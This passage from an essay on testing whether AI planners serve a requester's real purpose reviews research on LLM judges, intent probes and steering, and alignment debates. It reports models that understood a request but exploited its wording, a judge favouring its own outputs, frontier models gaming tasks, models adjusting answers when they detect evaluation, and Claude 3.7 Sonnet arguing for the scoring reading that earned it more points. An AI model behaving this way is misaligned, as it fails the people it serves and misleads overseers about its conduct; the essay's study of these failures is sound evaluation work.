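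These judges come closer to measuring intent, but they score every story on coherence, realism and whether the plot reaches the required ending. Only the ending comes from the request. Someone who asked for a fairy tale might not want realism. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge may undervalue unconventional solutions.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, define creativity as novelty multiplied by quality. A work with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.5 scores 0.45, the same as one with those values reversed. Someone requesting the work, such as a council, might strongly prefer one of the two, but the formula doesn't include how much novelty they wanted.

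Researchers tested 26 open models on 15 benchmarks, measuring novelty by the share of four-word sequences that do not appear in a large collection of text. On one creative writing benchmark, they sorted the prompts and responses into five groups, from the most common to the rarest. They ranked the models within each group by a reward model's scores and compared these rankings with one from public votes on creative writing. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.06 and 0.15 in the three more common groups, and 0.39 and 0.33 in the two rarer groups.

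A planner that does well on ordinary requests may therefore not be the one people prefer for an unusual commission, and most public art is for an unusual place. However, a benchmark of science questions showed a similar pattern, with the highest agreement also in a rarer group. Wang and colleagues accept that their method doesn't separate creativity from general ability. It doesn't separate quality from intent either, because the reward model gives its own estimate of quality and the voters judged responses to other people's prompts.

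Their experiments also suggest that more novelty doesn't make up for a lack of understanding. They tried ten ways of making models more creative. Only one, a sampling method called min-p, raised quality on the rarest quarter of the material. It raised quality there by 17.7% but made the results less novel overall. Doubling the randomness of the models' word choices increased novelty by 36.5% but cut quality by more than half.

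The writer Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay about the models of 2024, objects to benchmarks that score each sample in isolation. That practice let the galactic stories keep scoring well. Gwern also complains that research on human preferences mostly predicts what is popular with the average person. If Gwern is right, a high score may show that a model writes in a style few people object to.

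The essay proposes many automatic tests but doesn't report results from them. Most would measure how much a model's outputs differ from one another, not how good they are or whether they follow the intent, and a model could score well by writing nonsense. But a few come close to measuring intent. One is to change a single requirement at a time, such as the tone or the setting, and see how much the text changes. Another is to have models match the endings of stories with their openings. If they can't, the model that wrote the stories probably steered them all towards the same ending.

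The city could use a version of the matching test. A tester would collect the planner's proposals for ten places, remove the names, and ask residents to match each proposal to its brief. Random guessing would get one right on average. If residents did no better, the planner would be ignoring the briefs, however attractive its proposals were. Even if residents matched all ten correctly, that wouldn't prove the planner had understood the purposes, since a mention of coal would be enough to identify the mining district.

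### Scores for fit to the user's purpose

In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) tried to measure directly how well the work fits its purpose. 5W3H stands for eight questions a brief should answer: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. This resembles the six-part brief for the city, so the results are relevant to whether such forms help.

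Three models each carried out 60 tasks in business analysis, technical explanation and travel planning. Each task was given as a short request, as the eight answers in computer-readable data, and as the same kind of information in ordinary prose. An LLM judge scored all 540 outputs from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including *goal alignment*, how well the output served what the user actually wanted. Goal alignment averaged 4.34 for short requests, 4.09 for data and 4.61 for prose. The prose version raised the score most for business tasks, by 0.68, but lowered it by 0.27 for travel, perhaps because a request for something like a Tokyo itinerary needs little explanation.

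One example shows why a separate score for goal alignment is useful. Someone needed a practical framework for deciding penalties, but a model given only the short request wrote a literary essay on law and morality. The judge gave the essay 4 for overall quality but 2 for goal alignment.

Nobody had written down what the user wanted before the experiment began. When the request was short, the judge guessed the most likely intent, so a model that made the same wrong guess could get full marks. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was also one of the three models under test. It gave its own responses to short requests an average of 4.93, compared with 4.15 for Qwen-Max's and 3.95 for Kimi's. The scores for adherence to constraints were uninformative for short requests. All 180 outputs received a perfect 5 because the requests contained no constraints to violate.

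A second study, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026), repeated the experiment in Chinese, English and Japanese, with 2,160 outputs. Structured prose averaged higher than short requests in Chinese (4.61 to 4.34) but lower in English (4.23 to 4.49) and Japanese (4.44 to 4.64). *Intent Signal Theory* later described the advantage as surviving translation, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. The comparison is confounded in all three languages because the settings for short requests allowed more randomness. One model also expanded some of the prompts, wrote some of the responses and judged all of them.

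In a companion study that Peng summarises, the LLM judge gave some outputs a perfect 5 for goal alignment but scored them poorly when it checked each part of the intent separately. People gave these outputs an average of 3.12. The outputs were already suspicious cases, so the gap doesn't represent all outputs. But people's scores also correlated much less with the judge's single overall score (0.251) than with its part-by-part score (0.695). A tester who must use an LLM judge should therefore ask it whether the proposal suits the neighbours, fits the site and leaves money for upkeep, not just whether it fits the intent.

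Even 0.695 leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and nobody in these studies judged public art. The city could use an LLM judge to sort proposals or look for missing permits, but people should decide whether a plan serves the purpose until someone has compared the LLM's judgments with theirs.

### A test for the city's planner

A good test for the planner would use pairs of briefs that contain the same order but call for different plans. In both briefs, the council has a million euros and asks for "as many new artworks as possible in public places", but a few facts in the supporting documents differ.

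In the *purpose brief*, according to the council's minutes, people hurry through the squares because nothing there is worth stopping for, and the council turned down a gift of stock prints last year. In the *control brief*, a flood has destroyed several hundred panels along a riverside picture trail. The council has promised to replace as many as it can afford, and according to the minutes, stock pictures will do. Somebody writes down the right reading of each brief before the planner sees it, so that nobody can adjust the intent to suit the proposal. The two sets of documents should match in length, tone and the placement of the deciding facts, so that the planner can't tell them apart by style.

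The tester prepares 200 such pairs, with different cities, budgets and reasons, and gives the planner each brief in a fresh conversation. The tester then removes any mention of floods or stock prints from the plans, which would reveal the brief. People who don't know which brief each plan answers judge whether it tries mainly to create places where people would stop or mainly to provide a large number of works. Gwern warns that paid raters increasingly use AI to do their work, so it would be sensible to have them read the plans on paper, in a room together.

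Suppose the results are as follows. The figures are invented.

| Brief | Plan serves the purpose of places to stop | Plan maximises the count |
|---|---|---|
| 200 purpose briefs | 120 | 80 |
| 200 control briefs | 50 | 150 |

The planner proposed the purpose-serving plan for 60% of the purpose briefs and 25% of the controls. The difference is 35 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for it is

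0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200)

or about 26 to 44 points. The documents clearly affect what the planner proposes. It is still far from reliable, since it gave the wrong kind of plan in 130 of 400 cases.

Without the controls, the tester would see only that the planner passed 120 of 200 tests. A planner that never read the supporting documents and always proposed four sculptures would pass all 200 and seem much better. With the controls, its difference would be zero, because it would propose four sculptures for every flooded trail as well. A planner that always filed the panels would also have a difference of zero.

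The controls also help testers catch a fix that only appears to work. Suppose the developer tells the planner to distrust any request for a large number, and purpose-serving plans rise from 120 to 190 on the purpose briefs but also from 50 to 160 on the controls. A tester who looked only at the purpose briefs would report that success had risen from 60% to 95%. But the difference between the purpose briefs and the controls has dropped from 35 points to 15, and the planner now gets 230 of the 400 briefs right, down from 270. It has mostly learned to ignore the number, even when a city wants its panels back.

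The interval assumes that the briefs are independent. If the tester wrote only 20 pairs and made ten light variations of each, the planner might respond the same way to all ten. In the worst case, the evidence would amount to only 20 pairs, and the interval would run from about 6 to 64 points. Writing many different pairs is better than changing the names in a few. The tester should also count how often the planner gets both briefs in a pair right, because this is the most direct evidence that it responded to the deciding facts.

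If raters misclassify one plan in ten at random, a true difference of 35 points shrinks to 28. Having two or three raters for each plan would help, and the tester should report how often they agree. If raters consistently disagree about a plan, it may serve both aims, as a hundred panels by one good artist might. Such plans need their own category, because assigning them to only one aim would penalise the planner for a good idea.

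The tester also has to decide how to handle a planner that asks what the council wants. Asking is often the right response, so it shouldn't count as a failure. But a planner that asks every time would get the answer without reading the documents. One solution is to run the test once with no questions allowed and once with a single question allowed, which a person answers from the written intent, and to report both results.

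A third set of briefs could state the purpose outright. If the planner then served that purpose in 180 of 200 cases, the 60 extra successes would suggest how often it fails because it has to infer the purpose. It would probably still fail in some cases for lack of skill, and human judges would need to assess the quality of the plans separately.

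## Telling a failure to recognise the intent from a failure to act on it

In the invented test with 200 purpose briefs, the planner filed the panels 80 times. It needs better information or ability if it never worked out what the council wanted, but different instructions or training if it knew and pursued the numerical target anyway. A council that mistakes the second fault for the first could spend months explaining a purpose the planner already understood.

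The plans don't show which failure occurred, because a hundred panels look the same either way. When the tester in that example stated the purpose, the planner got 60 more briefs right, which suggests it had failed to recognise the purpose. Experiments on small language models suggest another explanation.

### Why a text predictor would represent people's aims

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained only to predict text can come to represent the beliefs and aims of the text's author. Each document's author has a particular view and a reason for writing, so a model that works out what sort of author wrote it will predict the next sentence better.

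Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that were not labelled by author. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the time it wrote as that type would.

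He also cites a model that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. One unit inside it tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted this with 92% accuracy although the model was trained without star ratings. Fixing the unit at a high value made the model write favourable reviews, and fixing it at a low value made it write hostile ones.

Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's aims and that these influence what the models write, but not that the models share those aims. A text predictor that has inferred a council's purpose can use it to guess the council's next paragraph, but training to predict text doesn't teach the model to serve that purpose.

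### An experiment with birdhouses

*They Infer What You Meant*, by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, studies people who share something they have made and want either recognition or an evaluation. Every message ends the same way, with the sender presenting an object, such as a birdhouse, and saying that it works now. Only the clause before that differs. In one version the sender is proud and doesn't usually share such things, and in the other the sender wants to hear the flaws before publishing. Kwon used 60 objects with each of the two wishes, for a total of 120 messages.

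Kwon began with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and recorded its activations h just before it started to reply. The probe then estimated which wish the sender had:

P(wants recognition) = σ(w · h + b)

Training determines the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Kwon wrote eight versions of each wish, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising phrases. The probe was right every time at layer 24 of the model's 36 layers, but only 74% of the time at layer 6, so the model seems to compute the difference gradually as it processes the message. A classifier given only which words each message contained was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

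Yet only 65% of the model's ordinary replies honoured the wish for recognition. The rest offered unrequested feedback. Kwon scored the replies automatically with a word list. To check it, three people, including Kwon, marked 60 replies without knowing how the model had produced them. The word list matched their majority verdict on 88% of those replies.

Kwon then changed the activations while the model was writing, a technique called *steering*:

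h′ = h + α × m × w / ‖w‖

Here w / ‖w‖ is the direction that separates the two wishes at the chosen layer, m is the average size of the activations there, and α is the strength of the push. At layer 30, pushing towards recognition raised the share of honoured wishes from 65% to 82% with α = 0.5 and to 98% with α = 1. Stronger pushes made the replies incoherent.

The probe was equally accurate in five other models, but their behaviour varied.

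| Model | Honours the wish for recognition by default | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The failure is clear in the first three models, and the other three had little room to improve. Size explains only part of the difference, since Mistral-7B did better than a Qwen model twice as large.

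### What the probe does and does not establish

In the original messages, only the people who wanted an evaluation asked for anything, so the probe might have detected a request instead of a wish. Kwon wrote versions in which the others asked too, for example by begging the model just to celebrate with them. Across four models, the probe still scored about 90% or more, compared with 69% for the words alone. In another version, the sender stated no wish but said that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was for their portfolio. The probe scored between 87% and 95% across the six models, compared with 65% for the words alone.

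Kwon also tested two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the probe was right 99% of the time in both. This fits Andreas's argument well, because those models had only learned to predict text.

The steering results also needed a control, since any large disturbance might have stopped a model from offering feedback. Kwon tried 48 random directions of the same strength on each of two models, and none changed the amount of feedback as much as the learned direction. Pushing Qwen2.5-3B one way along the learned direction produced feedback in 17 of 24 replies, and pushing it the other way produced feedback in 3.

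But steering towards recognition also made the models withhold criticism from people who had asked for it. Llama gave them feedback 68% of the time before steering and 42% afterwards. In the two smaller Qwen models, this fell from about 80% to about 10%. Kwon argues that the direction still represents the wish, because it is nearly at right angles to the direction that best separates replies with feedback from replies without. That may be true, but the steered models were no longer responding to what each person wanted, much like the planner whose developer taught it to distrust any request for a large number. The effect on the smallest model also faded in longer replies, which began with congratulations and then returned to advice.

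The biggest weakness in the argument is that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe might tell from the planner's activations whether the council's minutes were in Polish, even if that made no difference to the plan. At layer 24, where the probe was already perfect, steering barely changed the replies (67% honoured the wish, compared with 65%). Steering worked only from layer 28. Kwon takes this to mean that the model represents the wish before using it, but concedes that the same pattern is common for information that models do act on. In another experiment, on people who wanted either sympathy or help with a problem, the probe scored between 71% and 86%, but steering in random directions changed the replies about as much as steering in the learned one.

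Strong evidence indicates that these models could distinguish the two wishes, but the evidence about why some ignored the difference is weaker. It comes from one researcher's work on small open models, using a wish with only two possible values. A council's purpose could have many more values, and developers of the most capable models don't generally let outsiders examine the activations.

Kwon found that an explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised the share of wishes that Qwen2.5-3B honoured from 65% to 93%, even though the model's activations already distinguished the two wishes perfectly. This bears directly on the planner's 60 extra successes, because it shows that stating a purpose can help a system that already had the information. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 45%, apparently because the model took it as encouragement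 to help.

### Loopholes

People can also understand a request without fulfilling it. A worker whose boss asks for "some paper" in the printer can add a single sheet and claim to have obeyed. The psychologist Sophie Bridgers and colleagues have studied this behaviour in children and adults. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), a person who exploits a loophole has to know their own goal, infer the other person's, see that the two conflict, and notice that the wording is ambiguous. A worker who misunderstood the boss could also add one sheet, but only by accident.

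Choi and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Giving away one ring satisfies the wording, though the user almost certainly wanted more. They separately asked the model whether the user wanted one ring or more than one.

Llama-3.1-70B answered that question correctly every time, yet it gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also understood the request and exploited the wording, even when it had 10,000 objects to spare. Several other models understood equally well and gave more. The object's value made little difference, whereas a person would presumably give away paper clips more readily than sports cars. The models also did not respond consistently to whether a request came from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate,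 which does affect people's use of loopholes.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the experiment gave them a reason to be stingy. Llama followed one instruction over another, which doesn't show that it is stingy by nature. The city's planner faces a similar conflict if its order asks for as many works as possible and the minutes show that the council wants something else. The experiment's design is the part that is useful to the council, because Choi and colleagues asked about the intent separately from the task and could then compare whether a model recognised the intent with whether it acted on it.

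### The dispute over what understanding proves

Researchers have argued about this gap for much longer, mostly with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in mind. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned that such a machine would act as programmed, and that the program might poorly match its makers' intentions. Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, compared the machine to a genie that knows what you want but doesn't care.

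Bensinger argues that programmers have to give a system its goals before it is clever enough to help them, while their own understanding of human values is still poor. The system may later understand those values better than they do, but it will judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Telling it to adopt the right values once it is clever enough doesn't solve the problem, because the programmers would first have to specify what "the right values" means. A MIRI research agenda compares such a system to people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

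Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, replied that language models had made part of this problem easier than MIRI had expected. He distinguished between writing down a function that judges outcomes roughly as people do and getting an AI system to pursue what that function recommends. He argued that MIRI had treated both as hard, yet anyone could now describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. This required more than understanding, since a system that understood people might still lie or keep quiet, but GPT-4 gave usable answers. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He left open how hard it is to get a system to pursue what the function recommends.

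A year later, Barnett conceded that he had worded the post carelessly and restated its main point. Older thought experiments imagined a machine that took "make as many paperclips as you can" literally, with disastrous results. He wrote that this fear doesn't fit current language models well, because they usually do what their users mean.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that grants wishes by making a specified outcome happen, with a button for users who regret their wish. A burning beam crushes one user before he can press the button, and this outcome scores very well. Barnett had read the essay as a warning about how hard wishes are to specify. Yudkowsky said the hidden complexity matters because all of it has to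 be part of the system's goals, and a system can predict human wishes perfectly without having any of them as goals.

In other replies to Barnett's post, one commenter pointed out that a short program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, which nobody would consider progress. Another objected that a language model is much more useful than a stranger, because a system built on it could consult its knowledge at every step. A third argued that better knowledge makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so the important question is whether training finds the intended goal more easily than competing goals. Someone else asked how the sceptics knew that GPT-4 merely predicted people's preferences and didn't share them. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the real task was to make powerful systems care robustly, including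 in new situations and under much stronger optimisation.

Barnett seems right that today's systems are poorly described as simply failing to understand English. But "usually" leaves room for many exceptions, since every frontier model in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study gamed its task at least sometimes in most settings. Yudkowsky's distinction is also useful for systems well short of superintelligence, because Llama could say exactly what the user wanted and still hand over one ring. A model that acts on people's wishes today might not keep doing so if it became far more powerful. No test of a city's planner will settle whether it would, but the council only needs to know whether the planner's knowledge affects its plans.

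### A diagnosis from answers and plans

A tester can investigate this without access to the model's activations. The tester should run each step in a fresh conversation, because a planner that has just explained the council's purpose may plan differently, and one that has just filed the panels may defend them.

1. Give the planner the brief and the supporting documents, and keep its plan.
2. Give it the same material and ask what the council wants the money to achieve.
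3. Show it two plans for the brief, one with a hundred stock pictures and one with fewer, better works, and ask which the council would prefer. Vary which plan comes first.
4. Compare both answers with the plan from the first step.
5. Add a sentence to the brief that states the purpose outright, and ask for a new plan.

The table gives the likeliest explanation for each pattern when the council wanted places to stop.

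| Answers about the purpose | Original plan | Plan with the purpose stated | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Panels | Places to stop | The planner did not recognise the intent | Put more evidence in the brief, or let the planner ask |
| Right | Panels | Places to stop | It could recognise the intent but did not act on it | State the purpose in every brief, and remove the number |
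| Right | Panels | Panels | The number outweighs the purpose | Train the planner differently, or replace it |
| Right | Dull sculptures | Dull sculptures | It is trying to serve the purpose but lacks the skill | Bring in artists, or use a more capable system |
| Wrong | Places to stop | Places to stop | It may propose such plans whatever the brief | Try the briefs from the flooded city |

The two answers can also conflict. A planner may answer that the council wants "meaningful places" and then pick the stock pictures, which suggests that it has learned the phrase but cannot apply it.

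Suppose the tester applies the procedure to the 80 purpose briefs that produced panels (the figures are again invented). The planner answers both questions correctly for 56 of them and gets at least one wrong for the other 24. Stating the purpose corrects 46 of the 56 plans and 14 of the 24. So only 14 of the 60 corrected plans appear to have failed at first because the planner didn't recognise the intent. In the other 46 cases, the planner could already identify the purpose, and stating it apparently led the planner to act on it. A council that had paid for a thorough survey of residents' wishes would have spent most of the money on information the planner could already infer.

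The tester should also rerun the 80 unchanged briefs. A planner's output varies between runs, so some briefs that failed the first time will succeed the second time by chance, and the tester shouldn't attribute those successes to the new sentence.

Deleting "as many as possible" from the order is another useful test, but its result is harder to interpret. If the planner then drops the panels, it may have recognised the council's purpose earlier but put the number first. However, the phrase is also evidence about what the council wants, so a planner that had sincerely misread the council would also drop the panels.

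### Why the answers can mislead

A correct answer shows that the planner can work out the purpose when asked, but not that it did so while planning, since the question may have prompted reasoning that the order did not. The second row of the table therefore covers both a planner that ignored the purpose and one that never considered it. The council can try the same remedy first in either case, because a sentence about the purpose could help both.

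The planner may also give the answer it expects the tester to like. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that strong models can detect an evaluation and adjust their answers to seem more desirable. A question such as "Does the council want good art or just lots of it?" hints at the preferred answer, so the tester would do better to ask what the money is for. The tester can also ask the same questions about the flooded city, because a planner that praises "meaningful places" there too is reciting an answer.

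Wrong answers can mislead in a different way. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues gave models an ambiguous tax rule and asked whether the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay more or less. The expected answer was "more", but Llama-3.1-70B gave it only 7% of the time. Many models reasoned that high rates encourage avoidance or slow the economy, so the government would be better off with less. This reasoning reflects a debatable view of taxation rather than a failure to understand the rule. If the planner names a purpose that the tester didn't expect, the tester should read the planner's reasons before marking the answer wrong.

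Choi and colleagues caution that they can't know whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer faithfully explains what the model did. In a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed both readings and then argued for the one that earned it more points. This suggests that it knowingly ignored the intent, but doesn't prove it. Similarly, the planner's reasoning might mention only the budget when the number of works decided the plan. If its explanation and its plans disagree over many briefs, the council should rely on the plans.
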